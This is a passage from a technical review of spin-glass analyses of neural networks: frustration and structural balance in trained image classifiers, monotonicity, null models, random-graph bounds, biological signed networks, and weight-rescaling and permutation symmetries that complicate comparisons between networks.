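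The opposite case occurs when a single layer of weights without ReLU is trained to reproduce the outputs of a fixed matrix whose entries are set to +1 or −1 by coin toss. With squared error and enough varied examples, the loss is convex with a single minimum, so gradient descent finds the matrix from any start. The trained weights are then random signs, and minimising their frustration is the Gale-Berlekamp game. The trained network therefore has the spin energy landscape of a disordered magnet, even though training was easy.

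## Does low frustration show learned order?

Unlike the layer that learned a matrix of coin tosses, real image classifiers may have some order in their weights. Wendin and colleagues attribute the low frustration of their seven networks to such order. They think training creates it and that it should make the outputs more predictable. They suggest it is a new form of implicit regularisation, a kind of simplicity that training produces even though the loss doesn't reward it. Implicit regularisation interests researchers because large networks can memorise random labels, so a low training loss alone can't explain why they usually do well on new data.

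### From balanced weights to monotone outputs

The proposed link between frustration and behaviour is monotonicity. Suppose every input and output is marked +1 or −1. The network is monotone for this choice of signs if raising some or all of the inputs marked +1 and lowering some or all of those marked −1 never lowers an output marked +1 or raises an output marked −1.

Wendin and colleagues prove that a structurally balanced network is monotone in this sense if its activation functions never decrease, as with ReLU. The pattern comes from the gauge transformation that makes every weight non-negative.

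The proof uses the chain rule. In a plain stack with weight matrices W_1 to W_h, a small change in the input changes the output through the matrix

J = W_h D_(h−1) W_(h−1) ⋯ D_1 W_1

where each D_k is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes, none of them negative. Biases are constants, so they drop out. Now let S_k be the diagonal matrix of signs for layer k. Two copies of S_k around D_k cancel, which gives

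S_h J S_0 = (S_h W_h S_(h−1)) D_(h−1) (S_(h−1) W_(h−1) S_(h−2)) ⋯ D_1 (S_1 W_1 S_0).

Balance means that no bracket contains a negative number, so the product contains none either. A small push along the input signs therefore never moves an output against its own sign. The same holds for a large push, which is the sum of small pushes along a straight line. Balance also means that all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so their contributions never offset each other.

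The converse is false, because a monotone network can be unbalanced. Consider a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and the output 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Its four weights are 1, 1, 2 and −1, which form a frustrated loop with an ε of 0.2. But the output equals ReLU(x), which never decreases as x increases. Balance is necessary only under a stricter definition that requires every hidden neuron and every output to respond monotonically to its direct inputs.

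Perfect balance would also severely limit what a network can compute. Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. Raising the first input must raise the output if the second is 0 and lower it if the second is 1, so no sign pattern makes this task monotone. By the theorem, any ReLU network that performs it must be frustrated. One solution is ReLU(x_1 + x_2) − 2 ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), which has an ε of 1/7. Less frustration is therefore not always better, and Wendin and colleagues describe an exactly monotone function as "trivial".

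### Pushing images along the pattern

The theorem guarantees nothing for a network with an ε of about 0.4, so Wendin and colleagues tested the outputs directly. They perturbed each of 1,000 images 100 times, moving each pixel value by a random amount in the direction given by its sign in the best arrangement they had found. They also varied the overall size of the perturbation. After each perturbation they recorded Ω, the share of the network's 1,000 outputs that moved in the direction given by their signs.

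A score, λ, summarises each network's results. λ is the largest number for which Ω differs from 0.5 by at least λ in at least a fraction 2λ of the tests. A score of 0.25, for example, means that in at least half of the tests, at least 75% of the outputs moved the same way relative to their signs. An exactly monotone network scores 0.5. The seven trained networks scored between 0.1 and 0.25. Networks with new random weights almost never exceeded 0.05, and neither did the trained networks when a random sign pattern replaced the computed one.

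λ counts movement against the predicted direction as well as movement along it. In four of the seven networks, some images moved most outputs as predicted and others moved most outputs the opposite way. Wendin and colleagues explain that a frustrated network has both positive and negative paths between the same input and output, and that ε can't show which will prevail. So the outputs tend to move together, but the pattern doesn't determine the direction. This is a weaker property than the term "near-monotone" suggests.

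It is also weaker than we might expect from an ε of 0.4. Suppose a neuron has 400 inputs of equal strength, 60% of them satisfied. If all the inputs move along the pattern, 240 push the neuron the right way and 160 push it the wrong way. The net push of 80 is four times the imbalance of about 20 that random signs would typically produce. If every neuron were like this, nearly all of them would move as predicted in every layer, and Ω would be close to 1. The measured values are much lower, often below 0.5, so the order is probably stronger in some parts of the network than in others. AlexNet's fully connected layers, for instance, compute its outputs but contain less than a tenth of its couplings, so they hardly affect ε.

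The comparison with untrained networks is good evidence that training changed how the outputs respond. The random-pattern baseline is less informative. Wendin and colleagues describe it as replacing the signs of both the inputs and the outputs. If the new output signs are chosen by coin toss, about half the outputs will match them however the outputs move, and λ will be only about 0.03 even if all 1,000 rise together. A fairer control would keep the computed output signs and change the image in another simple way, such as brightening all of it.

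For any one image, nearly all the perturbations moved most outputs the same way. Wendin and colleagues call this remarkable, but the perturbations of an image were already similar because their amounts were all positive and came from a uniform distribution. If that distribution starts at zero, the cosine of the angle between two perturbations is about 0.75, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

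The networks also kept the same predicted class in about 90% of cases when the perturbation had size 4. Wendin and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks are robust along the pattern, but they don't compare the result with perturbations of the same size in other directions. The perturbation is also small. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a perturbation of total length 4 changes a typical one by about 0.01, or 1% of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

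### How much frustration chance produces

The earlier cancellation argument put the ε of random weights below 0.5 by an amount of order 1/√d, where d is the number of connections per neuron. A theorem about cutting graphs supplies the missing constant. Dembo, Montanari and Sen (2015), in *Extremal Cuts of Sparse Random Graphs*, considered random graphs in which each of n nodes has d links. They proved that the best division into two groups cuts about

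n (d/4 + 0.763 √(d/4))

links when n is very large and d is also large. The constant 0.763 is the depth of the ground state in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. The graph has nd/2 links in total, so the share left uncut is

1/2 − 0.763/√d.

The link with MAX-CUT implies that this share is ε when every coupling is −1. *Optimization on Sparse Random Hypergraphs and Spin Glasses* (Sen, 2016) extended the result to couplings with random signs, which have the same ε, and to unequal weights. For unequal weights with a mean of zero, the theorem implies that 0.763/√d must be multiplied by the root-mean-square weight divided by the average absolute weight. This ratio is 1 for equal weights, 1.25 for a Gaussian distribution and 1.41 for a Laplace distribution, which has more very small and very large values. Large weights lower ε because a neuron can satisfy its few strong couplings while leaving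 many weak ones unsatisfied.

Trained weights tend to include more extreme values. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) found that the weights of small fully connected and convolutional networks were closer to a Laplace distribution than to a Gaussian. In a deeper network, this was true mainly of the lower layers.

The table shows the formula's results for the seven networks. Each coupling joins two neurons, so d is twice the number of couplings divided by the number of neurons.

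| Network | Average connections per neuron, d | ε by chance, equal weights | ε by chance, Gaussian weights | ε by chance, Laplace weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet | 144 | 0.436 | 0.420 | 0.410 |
| SqueezeNet | 232 | 0.450 | 0.437 | 0.429 |
| GoogLeNet (PyTorch) | 604 | 0.469 | 0.461 | 0.456 |
| GoogLeNet (MATLAB) | 632 | 0.470 | 0.462 | 0.457 |
| AlexNet (MATLAB) | 1,436 | 0.480 | 0.475 | 0.472 |
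| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 1,798 | 0.482 | 0.477 | 0.475 |
| ResNet18 | 1,856 | 0.482 | 0.478 | 0.475 |

In ResNet18, an ε of 0.4 would be far below anything that random weights of these kinds could produce. But in ShuffleNet it would be only 0.01 below the value for random Laplace weights, so it would be weak evidence of order.

These figures are only a guide. The theorems assume a random graph and independent weights, whereas a convolutional network has layers, many short loops, repeated weights and widely varying numbers of connections per neuron. The formula also gives an ε of 0.42 for an untrained ShuffleNet with Gaussian weights, but the reported value for untrained networks is roughly 0.5. Either ShuffleNet's structure makes it more frustrated than a random graph, or the greedy search stopped well short of the ground state. If the search stopped short, it may have exaggerated the gap between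 trained and untrained weights.

The formula does fit one detail of the results. Wendin and colleagues found slightly lower frustration with the Gaussian weights of He initialisation than with the uniform weights of Xavier initialisation. The ratio is lower for a uniform distribution, at 1.15.

### Weights that lean towards one sign

An excess of one sign lowers frustration much more efficiently than optimizing the spins does. If 60% of the coupling strength is positive, setting every spin to +1 gives an e(s) of 0.4 without any search. An excess of negative weights has the same effect in a plain stack, because flipping the spins in every second layer makes those weights positive. Sen shows that the contribution of a nonzero average weight grows as d, whereas that of random variation grows only as √d. In ResNet18, a positive share of just 52% would lower frustration as much as the best possible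 spin arrangement does for weights of equal magnitude and random sign.

This could explain, without invoking convolutions, why the null model that shuffles weights within each layer (N1) was less frustrated than the one that shuffles them across layers (N2). Wendin and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to convolutional structure. For example, two layers might have the same total weight strength, with 60% of it positive in the first and 60% negative in the second. Flipping the output neurons makes both layers 60% positive, so ε is at most 0.4. N1 preserves this bound because each layer keeps its own weights. N2 mixes the layers, which leaves each with about half its strength positive and an ε close to that of random signs.

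Leaning neurons can explain why the trained networks were less frustrated than N1, although leaning layers can't. Suppose half the neurons in a layer receive mostly positive weights and the other half mostly negative ones. The layer has no overall excess of either sign, but flipping the second half of the neurons satisfies most of the layer's strength. N1 removes this advantage by scattering the weights among the neurons. Training would still have created the order, since freshly drawn weights have almost none of it, but the order would be simple enough to find by counting each neuron's positive and negative weights, without using a spin glass.

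Researchers who study social networks have met the same problem. Hao and Kovács (2023), in *Proper network randomization is key to assessing social balance*, argue that a null model should preserve both the connections and each node's numbers of positive and negative links. *Testing structural balance theories in heterogeneous signed networks* (2023) also introduces null models that preserve each node's mix of links. The stricter comparison doesn't necessarily weaken the evidence for balance. It changed Hao and Kovács's results qualitatively, and they found most social networks consistently balanced. An equivalent null model for neural networks would show whether any of the gap remains once each neuron keeps its own mix of signs.

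The pooling links are always positive, and none of the null models shuffles them. These links are probably too few to matter much. A neuron that pools a 3 × 3 window has nine of them, while the networks have 72 to 928 couplings per neuron. N1 and N2 also preserve the total strength of the other couplings, so the pooling links make up the same share of the total strength as in the trained network. The comparison with new random weights is less controlled, because their typical size may differ from that of the trained weights.

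The tiny p-values don't help choose between explanations, because they reflect only repeated searches of the same weights. The agreement across all seven networks is stronger evidence. If the trained network and N1 were equally likely to be less frustrated, this agreement would have a 1 in 128 chance of occurring, or 1 in 32 if the two AlexNets count as one network and the two GoogLeNets as another.

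### Signs that look like coin tosses

The signs of trained weights show little order when examined directly. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) wanted to compress networks to less than one bit per weight, which is possible only if the signs are compressible. They took three pretrained networks, including a ResNet18, and replaced the weights with their signs. The singular values of the resulting matrices, which measure a matrix's strength along each of its independent directions, had almost the same distribution as those of random matrices. Each sign carried close to one bit of information, as a random sign would.

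Sakai and Ichikawa also trained a transformer from scratch and found that most of its weights kept their initial signs. A weight can change sign only by crossing zero, and most weights never get close enough. Across models with about 30 million to over 10 billion weights, sign changes were rarer in larger models. Most of the randomness in the signs therefore comes from initialization.

These results are compatible with an ε of 0.4, although they seem to contradict the claim of learned order. If a spin arrangement predicted 60% of the signs correctly, each sign would still carry 0.97 bits of information. A single collective pattern would add only one large singular value and barely affect the distribution of the others. In the small networks that Barney and colleagues studied, nearly all the order came from one singular direction.

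Training could lower frustration without changing any signs, by strengthening the weights that already fit an arrangement. In a random network with as many connections as ResNet18 and couplings of equal strength, the best arrangement satisfies about 52% of the couplings. If training made the satisfied couplings 1.4 times as strong as the rest, they would make up 60% of the total strength. Recalculating ε with every weight replaced by its sign would show how much of the order depends on the sizes of the weights.

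### The biological precedent

The idea that low frustration is a sign of useful organisation comes from biology. In *Monotone and near-monotone network structure (part I)*, Sontag suggested that evolution may favour nearly monotone networks because they respond predictably even when cells differ in their chemistry. The gene-regulation network of yeast has 1,082 links through which genes activate or inhibit one another. An approximate algorithm made this network balanced by deleting 43 links, while random networks of the same size needed about 137 deletions.

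Aref and Wilson (2019), in *Balance and Frustration in Signed Networks*, later calculated the exact minimum number of frustrated links in each of four biological networks. They compared each network with 500 versions that had the same links but shuffled signs.

| Network | Links | Links to remove for balance | Average after shuffling signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation | 1,080 | 41 | 124.3 ± 5.0 |
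| *E. coli* gene regulation | 3,215 | 371 | 653.4 ± 7.7 |
| EGF receptor signalling | 779 | 193 | 149.0 ± 5.3 |
| Macrophage signalling | 1,425 | 332 | 255.7 ± 8.5 |

The two gene-regulation networks are much less frustrated than expected by chance, whereas the two signalling networks are over eight standard deviations more frustrated. Both kinds of network are useful in living cells. Frustration far above or below the null model's value shows that the signs aren't random, but it can't be used to judge how well the network works.

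Opposing paths can be useful. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (Sontag, 2025) describes circuits in which a fast path activates an output and a slower path suppresses it. Such a circuit produces a short pulse or adapts to a lasting stimulus. Feedforward image classifiers don't respond over time, but they too may need opposing paths, as the task with two inputs shows.

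Nodes whose connections mostly share one sign are an important part of the explanation for low frustration in biological networks. Iacono and Altafini found that 71% of the proteins that regulate genes in *E. coli* act only as activators or only as inhibitors. They call this concentration of one sign at a node "sign packing". All four gene-regulation networks they studied had more of it than expected by chance, but none of the signalling or metabolic networks did. The neural-network study doesn't report the mix of signs at each neuron.

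Iacono and Altafini warn that the difference between gene-regulation and signalling networks may come from how researchers draw them. In a gene-regulation network, one link stands for a long chain of molecular steps, whereas a signalling network shows individual chemical reactions, which often form short frustrated loops. Wendin and colleagues made similar choices when they unrolled the convolutions and assigned strengths to the pooling links, and other choices could change ε.

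The choice of measure also matters. *Testing structural balance theories in heterogeneous signed networks* found biological networks to be strongly frustrated, but it based this on triangles, and Aref and Wilson counted only 70 triangles in the yeast network. *Structural balance in complex networks* calls the relevance of balance "less settled" in biological networks than in some social ones.

### Testing the regularisation claim

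If low frustration is a form of implicit regularisation, it should emerge during training and be related to performance on new data. Wendin and colleagues measured only finished networks. They suggest this interpretation but say that further analysis is needed before frustration can serve as a measure of complexity.

The most direct experiment would measure ε repeatedly during one training run, using the initial weights as a baseline with the same connections. Barney and colleagues saw collective order grow during training, but they tracked a freezing temperature instead of frustration. Recording the mix of signs at each neuron at the same time would also help. If ε fell only as fast as the signs became unbalanced, the imbalance would probably explain the whole drop.

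Some of the runs should use random labels. A network that has memorised them can't do better than guessing on new images, so if its ε fell as far as that of a normally trained network, low frustration would not explain generalisation. This could happen, since Li found that wrong labels increased the overlaps between replicas at higher temperatures. The runs should also leave out explicit regularisation, such as penalties on large weights. Some of the pretrained networks contain dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting, so any order in those networks might result from dropout.

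Testing whether lower frustration is linked to higher accuracy would require many copies of one architecture that fit their training data equally well but differ in test accuracy. The seven published networks are unsuitable because their numbers of connections differ too much. If the less frustrated copies were reliably more accurate, by more than their weight sizes and sign mixes would predict, the regularisation claim would have much stronger support.

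Testing transformers would show whether the effect extends beyond convolutional networks. Stosic and colleagues compared trained transformers only with shuffles across the whole network, and no one has reported the stricter comparison with shuffles within each layer. The monotonicity theorem doesn't cover transformers. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so the effect of one neuron on another can change sign from one text to the next. Many transformers also use the GELU activation function, which decreases slightly over part of its input range.

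## Are the symmetries of the energy symmetries of the network?

If low frustration explains how a network behaves, two networks that compute the same function should be equally frustrated. But some changes to a ReLU network's weights alter its frustration index without altering its function, and others do the reverse. The table shows the effects of three changes to a network's hidden neurons, or units.

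| Change | Spin energies and ε | Function with ReLU | Function with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the signs of all weights into and out of a unit | same | changes | same, if the unit's bias also flips |
| Multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by c | change | same | changes |
| Swap two units of a layer, with their biases and all their weights | same | same | same |

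The first row is the gauge transformation, applied to hidden units only. It preserves the function of a tanh network because tanh is odd (tanh(−q) = −tanh(q)), so the sign changes in a unit's incoming and outgoing weights cancel. ReLU is not odd, but ReLU(cq) = c ReLU(q) for any positive c, so multiplying a unit's input by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged.

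Whether the sign symmetry holds depends on the activation function. An appendix to *Exploring Loss Landscapes through the Lens of Spin Glass Theory* lists sign reversal, with an adjustment to the next layer's biases, among the changes that preserve a network's function, but doesn't specify the activation functions. The symmetry holds for the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, because reversing a unit's input changes its output from z to 1 − z, and a constant bias can make up the difference. For ReLU, which the paper's networks use, the difference is proportional to |q|, where q is the unit's input, so no constant can compensate for it.

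Sign reversal is also an exact symmetry for neurons that output only the sign of their input, as Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) note in *Deep Networks on Toroids*. Some of the networks that Barney and colleagues studied had such neurons, so in those networks the gauge symmetry of the energy was also a symmetry of the function they computed.

### Rescaling and flipping a single unit

A made-up network, not taken from any of the studies, is small enough to check by hand. It has one input, two hidden units and no biases, and computes

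y = ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(x).

This equals 0.5 ReLU(x), which never decreases as x increases. The four weights form a frustrated loop whose weakest coupling has strength 0.5, so ε = 0.5/3.5, or 0.143.

| Version | Weights into the two units | Weights out of them | ε | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | 1, −0.5 | 0.143 | 0.5 ReLU(x) |
| First unit rescaled by 10 | 10, 1 | 0.1, −0.5 | 0.009 | 0.5 ReLU(x) |
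| First unit's signs flipped | −1, 1 | −1, −0.5 | 0.143 | −ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x) |
| First unit rescaled and flipped | −10, 1 | −0.1, −0.5 | 0.009 | −ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x) |

Rescaling the first unit lowers ε to 0.1/11.6, about a sixteenth of its original value, but leaves the function unchanged. Flipping the unit's signs leaves ε at 0.143 but changes the function, which now rises from −2 at x = −2 to 0 at x = 0 and then falls to −1 at x = 2. This function is not monotone for any choice of signs. The last row combines both changes and has an ε of 0.009 with the same function as the sign flip alone.

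A network with ε close to zero is therefore not necessarily close to monotone. Wendin and colleagues' theorem still holds, because it requires exact balance and neither change alters the sign of any loop.

Rescaling can bring ε close to zero in any plain, fully connected stack of ReLU layers. Multiplying one hidden unit's incoming weights by a very large number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number puts nearly all the network's coupling strength in the incoming couplings. These meet at a single unit and form no loop, so some arrangement satisfies all of them, and ε is tiny even if every other coupling is unsatisfied. In a convolutional network that has to keep its shared kernels, the rescaling must apply to a whole filter at once. The filter's couplings can form loops, so ε approaches the frustration of that filter, which may not be small.

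Rescaling can also reverse the predicted direction of the output. In the original example, the best arrangement gives x and y the same sign, which correctly predicts that the output rises with the input. After rescaling, the coupling between the first unit and the output is the weakest. The best arrangement now leaves that coupling unsatisfied, which gives x and y opposite signs and predicts that the output falls as the input rises. Wendin and colleagues found that some images moved most outputs against the computed pattern, and attributed this to opposing paths. The pattern may also depend on how the network happens to distribute its weight sizes.

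However, training doesn't produce arbitrary scales. A penalty on squared weights is smallest when each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have the same sum of squares. In the example, balancing them changes the second unit's weights to 0.707 and −0.707 and raises ε to 0.207, the highest value that rescaling can give. Trained networks are therefore unlikely to resemble the extreme cases, but their scales still depend on the penalty and the initial weights. Two networks trained with different settings could differ in ε for reasons unrelated to what they compute.

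Uneven scales could also account for some of the gap between a trained network and N1, the null model that shuffles the weights within each layer. If a few units in a layer have much larger weights than the rest, spin arrangements can satisfy those units' couplings at the expense of the others. Shuffling spreads the large weights evenly across the units and removes this advantage, so part of the gap would reflect differences in scale between units rather than an orderly pattern of signs.

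The other spin-based measures also depend on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight doubles the freezing temperature T_c but does not change the output of a network of two-valued neurons without biases. A change in scale is probably not why T_c rose in the networks of Barney and colleagues, since the part of their equations that depends on squared weights barely changed. A difference in scale could partly explain why Stosic and colleagues found such different energy ranges for two transformers of the same family.

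### Giving every unit a fixed scale

One remedy is to rescale every network to a standard form before measuring it. Pittorino and colleagues do this for ReLU networks, working upwards from the first hidden layer. They divide each unit's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and multiply its outgoing weights by the same length. Every hidden unit then has an incoming weight vector of length 1, and the network still computes the same function.

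In the example, this turns the rescaled weights 10 and 0.1 back into 1 and 1, so both versions have an ε of 0.143. The value still depends on the convention, because giving each unit equal incoming and outgoing lengths is just as reasonable and produces 0.207. Pittorino and colleagues say other normalisations might be worth exploring. Networks are comparable, though, as long as they all use the same convention. Applying it to each trained network and its shuffled versions would show how much of the difference in ε comes from uneven scales.

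Another option is a measure based on the product of the weights along each path from an input to an output. Rescaling doesn't change this product, because a path through a rescaled unit gains one factor of c and one of 1/c. The example has two paths, with products 1 and −0.5 in all four versions. The measure could be the smallest share of total path strength that pushes an output the wrong way, over all choices of signs for the inputs and outputs only. Here it is 0.5/1.5, or one third. It would be zero exactly when the network is balanced, provided that every neuron lies on some path. Multiplying the weight matrices together gives the sums over all paths, so there is no need to list them.

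But flipping a hidden unit also leaves path products unchanged, so this measure can't distinguish the monotone function from the non-monotone one either. For positive x, both units are on in the original network, but only the second is on in the flipped one. The slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs depend on which units are on. The slope is 0 or 0.5 in the original network and 1 or −0.5 in the flipped one. Recording how often each slope changes sign across many images would measure monotonicity directly, without spins.

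### Does batch normalisation help?

Batch normalisation is a common way to keep the signals in a network at a steady size. During training, it takes a unit's input, subtracts the average over the current batch of examples, and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned number γ and adds another, β.

Batch normalisation adds to the freedom to rescale weights. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c also multiplies the average and standard deviation of its signal by c, so the normalised signal stays the same, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the outgoing weights don't need to change. If the first unit of the example had batch normalisation, multiplying only its incoming weight by 10 would leave the function unchanged but lower ε from 0.143 to 0.5/12.5, or 0.04.

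Wendin and colleagues build their graph from the raw weights, without the normalisation. Replacing each incoming weight w by γw/σ, where σ is the unit's standard deviation, would remove the new freedom but leave the old one, because multiplying γ and β by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c still preserves the function of a ReLU network. Removing both would require absorbing the normalisation into the weights and then giving each unit a standard length.

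Absorbing it would also make the sign of γ matter. Wendin and colleagues assume γ is positive, but ordinary training doesn't enforce this. A negative γ reverses the effect of a unit's incoming weights but not its outgoing ones, so it is not a gauge transformation and can change which loops are frustrated. Checking the signs of γ in the pretrained networks would be quick.

### Relabelled copies of a solution

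Swapping hidden units doesn't change ε, but it makes separately trained networks much harder to compare when the weights are the spins.

The units in a layer of 512 can be ordered in 512! ways. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate that a network with three such layers has about 10^3498 equivalent versions, and that ResNet50, a common image classifier, has about 10^55109. Each version has the same loss, so if one is a minimum, all are. A spin glass with fixed couplings has only one guaranteed symmetry, the flip of every spin. Since reordering units is enough to produce a huge number of minima in a network's loss landscape, their number isn't evidence of disorder.

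Barriers between minima can also come from how the units are labelled. In the rescaled example, the first unit has weights 10 and 0.1 and the second has weights 1 and −0.5. Swapping the two units doesn't change the function the network computes, 0.5 ReLU(x). But halfway along the straight line between the two versions, each unit has an incoming weight of 5.5 and an outgoing weight of −0.2, so the network computes −2.2 ReLU(x). The loss measured along this line would show a barrier between two networks that differ only in the order of their units.

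Overlaps have the same problem. For real-valued weights, overlap can be measured by the cosine of the angle between two networks' lists of weights. The original example and its swapped version have an overlap of only 0.31, although they are the same network in a different order. In a large network, the overlap would typically be close to 0.

The spins in replicas of a magnet don't need to be matched, because spin 7 sits on the same atom in every replica. In trained networks, the random starting weights determine which hidden unit learns which feature, so the seventh unit of one network need not correspond to the seventh unit of another. We would therefore expect an overlap near zero between two unaligned networks whether or not they had learned the same thing. Experimenters have to find the matching between units, but theorists can assume it. *From complex to simple* (2019), a replica theory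 of deep networks, assumes that all replicas use the same labels, on the grounds that every other labelling gives the same free energy.

### Matching units by their weights

Weight matching, one of the methods in *Git Re-Basin*, keeps network A fixed and looks for the order of network B's units that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. This is the same as maximising the overlap. The search works on one hidden layer at a time:

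1. Hold the order of every other layer fixed.
2. For each unit in A and each unit in B, calculate how well their incoming and outgoing weights agree.
3. Pair the units one to one so that the total agreement is as high as possible, and reorder B's layer accordingly.
4. Move to another layer, and continue until no layer changes.

Step 3 is an assignment problem, like giving each of 512 workers a different job. The Hungarian algorithm, which *Model Merging* (2026) gives as an example, solves it exactly in a reasonable time. Ordering all the layers together is much harder, because the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights. Their layer-by-layer search always stops, usually within seconds or minutes, but it may miss the best order, much as greedy descent may miss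 a ground state.

The same paper also tested pairing units that respond similarly to the same data. This worked about as well as matching them by weights but was far slower. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) uses weight matching to put the units of many networks into a common order before training a model to generate new weights.

Ainsworth and colleagues aligned the units of two ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10 and found no rise in loss anywhere on the line between the networks. This supports a conjecture that most solutions found by SGD lie in a single basin once their units are suitably reordered. For networks trained on ImageNet, a loss barrier remained after alignment, and barriers were harder to remove early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect without a barrier, so the single basin is a property of the solutions training finds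 rather than of the whole landscape.

Pittorino and colleagues removed both the scales and the order before comparing networks. They trained some networks with ordinary SGD, some with a method that seeks flat minima, and some from starting points chosen to produce poor generalisation. After standardisation, flatter solutions generalised better, lay closer together and had lower barriers between them. A path with one bend and almost no training errors joined nearly every pair of solutions. These patterns were stable only after the symmetries were removed. They fit the picture from simple models, in which training finds a large connected region with robust solutions near its centre and sharper ones further out.

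### Distances without alignment

The case for a spin-glass interpretation of the loss landscape looks stronger in *Exploring Loss Landscapes through the Lens of Spin Glass Theory*, where Liao and colleagues report several experiments on ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

They began with random walks from a trained network with 512 hidden units, adding Gaussian noise to all the weights at every step and recording the loss. The loss stayed flat at first, then rose to a high plateau when the steps were large. They suggest that the initial flat stretch may indicate the width of the minimum. A landscape with a single smooth bowl would also look flat near the bottom, so we can't tell from the walks whether there are many valleys. The apparent width also depends on scale. In the made-up example, adding 0.05 to the first unit's outgoing weight raises the slope of the output from 0.5 to 0.55. After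 rescaling by 10, the same step raises it from 0.5 to 1, although the two networks computed the same function before the step.

Liao and colleagues then swapped pairs of units in networks with 5, 10 or 20 hidden units and measured the test loss on the straight line between the original and the swapped version. More swaps produced a higher barrier, and more units produced a lower one. Both ends of the line compute the same function, so the barriers come only from how the units are labelled. The effect of width is less informative, because the two versions of a wider network are more alike before any loss is measured. Five swaps can move at most half the units in a 20-unit network but may move all of them in a 5-unit one.

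The third experiment is the closest to a test of replica symmetry breaking. Liao and colleagues trained up to 200 networks from different starting weights on MNIST and calculated the distance between every pair. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the distribution of distances had a single peak for networks of up to 256 hidden units, several for 512 and five for 1,024. With plain SGD, it had only one peak. When a clustering program grouped the closest Adam solutions at 1,024 units, they formed visible blocks, which Liao and colleagues compare to the grouping of states under replica symmetry breaking.

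They say they reordered the solutions to reduce the effect of permutation symmetry, but the algorithm they cite for this is the clustering program itself. It changes the order of whole networks in a list and doesn't match their units, so the distances are between unaligned networks. The several peaks may reflect the overall size of the weights, because the squared distance between two lists of weights with no overlap is the sum of their squared lengths. If the Adam runs ended with a few different weight sizes, the distances would form several peaks even if all the networks had learned the same function.

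The single peak with SGD is just as hard to interpret. For 1,024 units, the distances between solutions had a mean of 51.44 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Liao and colleagues conclude that these solutions are concentrated in a small area, but random vectors of equal norm with hundreds of thousands of entries are also nearly the same distance apart. Repeating the analysis after normalising and aligning the networks would show whether any clusters remain.

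### An undecided test on grokking networks

Opus and Lu did align their networks before comparing them, in their September 2026 study of whether the distribution of overlaps changes when a transformer groks. They trained 16 networks in each of four settings. Three settings used 25%, 30% or 40% of the possible sums as training data, and the fourth used random labels. No networks grokked before training ended in the 25% setting, 11 did in the 30% setting, and all 16 did in the 40% setting. Opus and Lu had decided in advance to analyse a setting only if at least 12 networks reached both the memorising and the generalising stage, so they analysed only the 40% setting, which had 120 pairs of networks.

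Their alignment program, which was based on weight matching, did not move the biases. A small change to the example shows why this matters. If the first unit has a bias of 1, the network computes ReLU(x + 1) − 0.5 ReLU(x), which is 1 at x = 0. Swapping the units' weights but not their biases gives ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(x + 1), which is −0.5 at x = 0.

Opus and Lu had tested the program by scrambling a network and restoring it, which brought the overlap back to 1. The test used the same faulty routine in both directions, so it showed only that the routine could undo itself. Comparing the network's outputs before and after scrambling would have revealed the mistake.

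The outcome was undetermined partly because of the faulty alignment, but also because of a separate rule that calculations in single and double precision must agree to within one part in a million. No pair met this standard, and rounding errors in a sum over 227,313 parameters made such agreement unlikely. The planned test for several peaks was also too weak to detect the changes that Opus and Lu later simulated. The spread of the overlaps increased by a factor of about 5.6 after grokking, but they warn that the quality of the alignment may have differed between the two stages.

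The three misplaced lists of biases contain only 768 parameters, so moving them correctly might change the overlaps very little. Chance agreement could matter more, because weight matching selects for agreement and will find some even between unrelated networks. For one pair of networks, alignment raised the overlap from −0.001 to 0.182. Each of the 512 hidden units has 128 incoming and 128 outgoing weights. The overlap of two unrelated lists of 256 weights has a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the best of 512 candidates is typically about three standard deviations above zero, or 0.19. The other parts of the network allow less chance agreement, so the figure for a whole network should be lower. Aligning pairs of untrained networks would provide the missing baseline.

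Correct permutations would still not remove every symmetry. Opus and Lu point out that the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units remains, and that the transformer's attention has a larger symmetry. The queries and keys act only in combination, so one can transform the queries in many ways and undo the effect by transforming the keys. For example, reversing the sign of every query and key weight leaves the attention unchanged. It does change the spin energy that Stosic and colleagues calculated, because they added the query, key and value matrices together.

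### Networks with gauge symmetry built in

A network can also be designed around the gauge symmetry from the start. *Gauged Neural Network*, by Kemuriyama, Matsui and Sakakibara, extends Hopfield's memory network by letting the couplings change along with the neurons. The neurons sit at the points of a three-dimensional lattice, and each neuron and each coupling between neighbours takes the value +1 or −1. The couplings in a spin glass are quenched, but here they are variables like the spins, as in the gauge theories of particle physics.

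The symmetry restricts which terms the energy can contain. Kemuriyama and colleagues use three:

- The usual product of two neighbouring spins and the coupling between them.
- The product of the four couplings around each small square of the lattice.
- The product of two neighbouring spins and the three couplings on a detour between them.

A gauge transformation leaves all three unchanged. When the second term has a positive coefficient, an unfrustrated square has lower energy than a frustrated one. Learning then tends to reduce frustration directly, whereas nothing in the training of an image classifier explicitly favors this.

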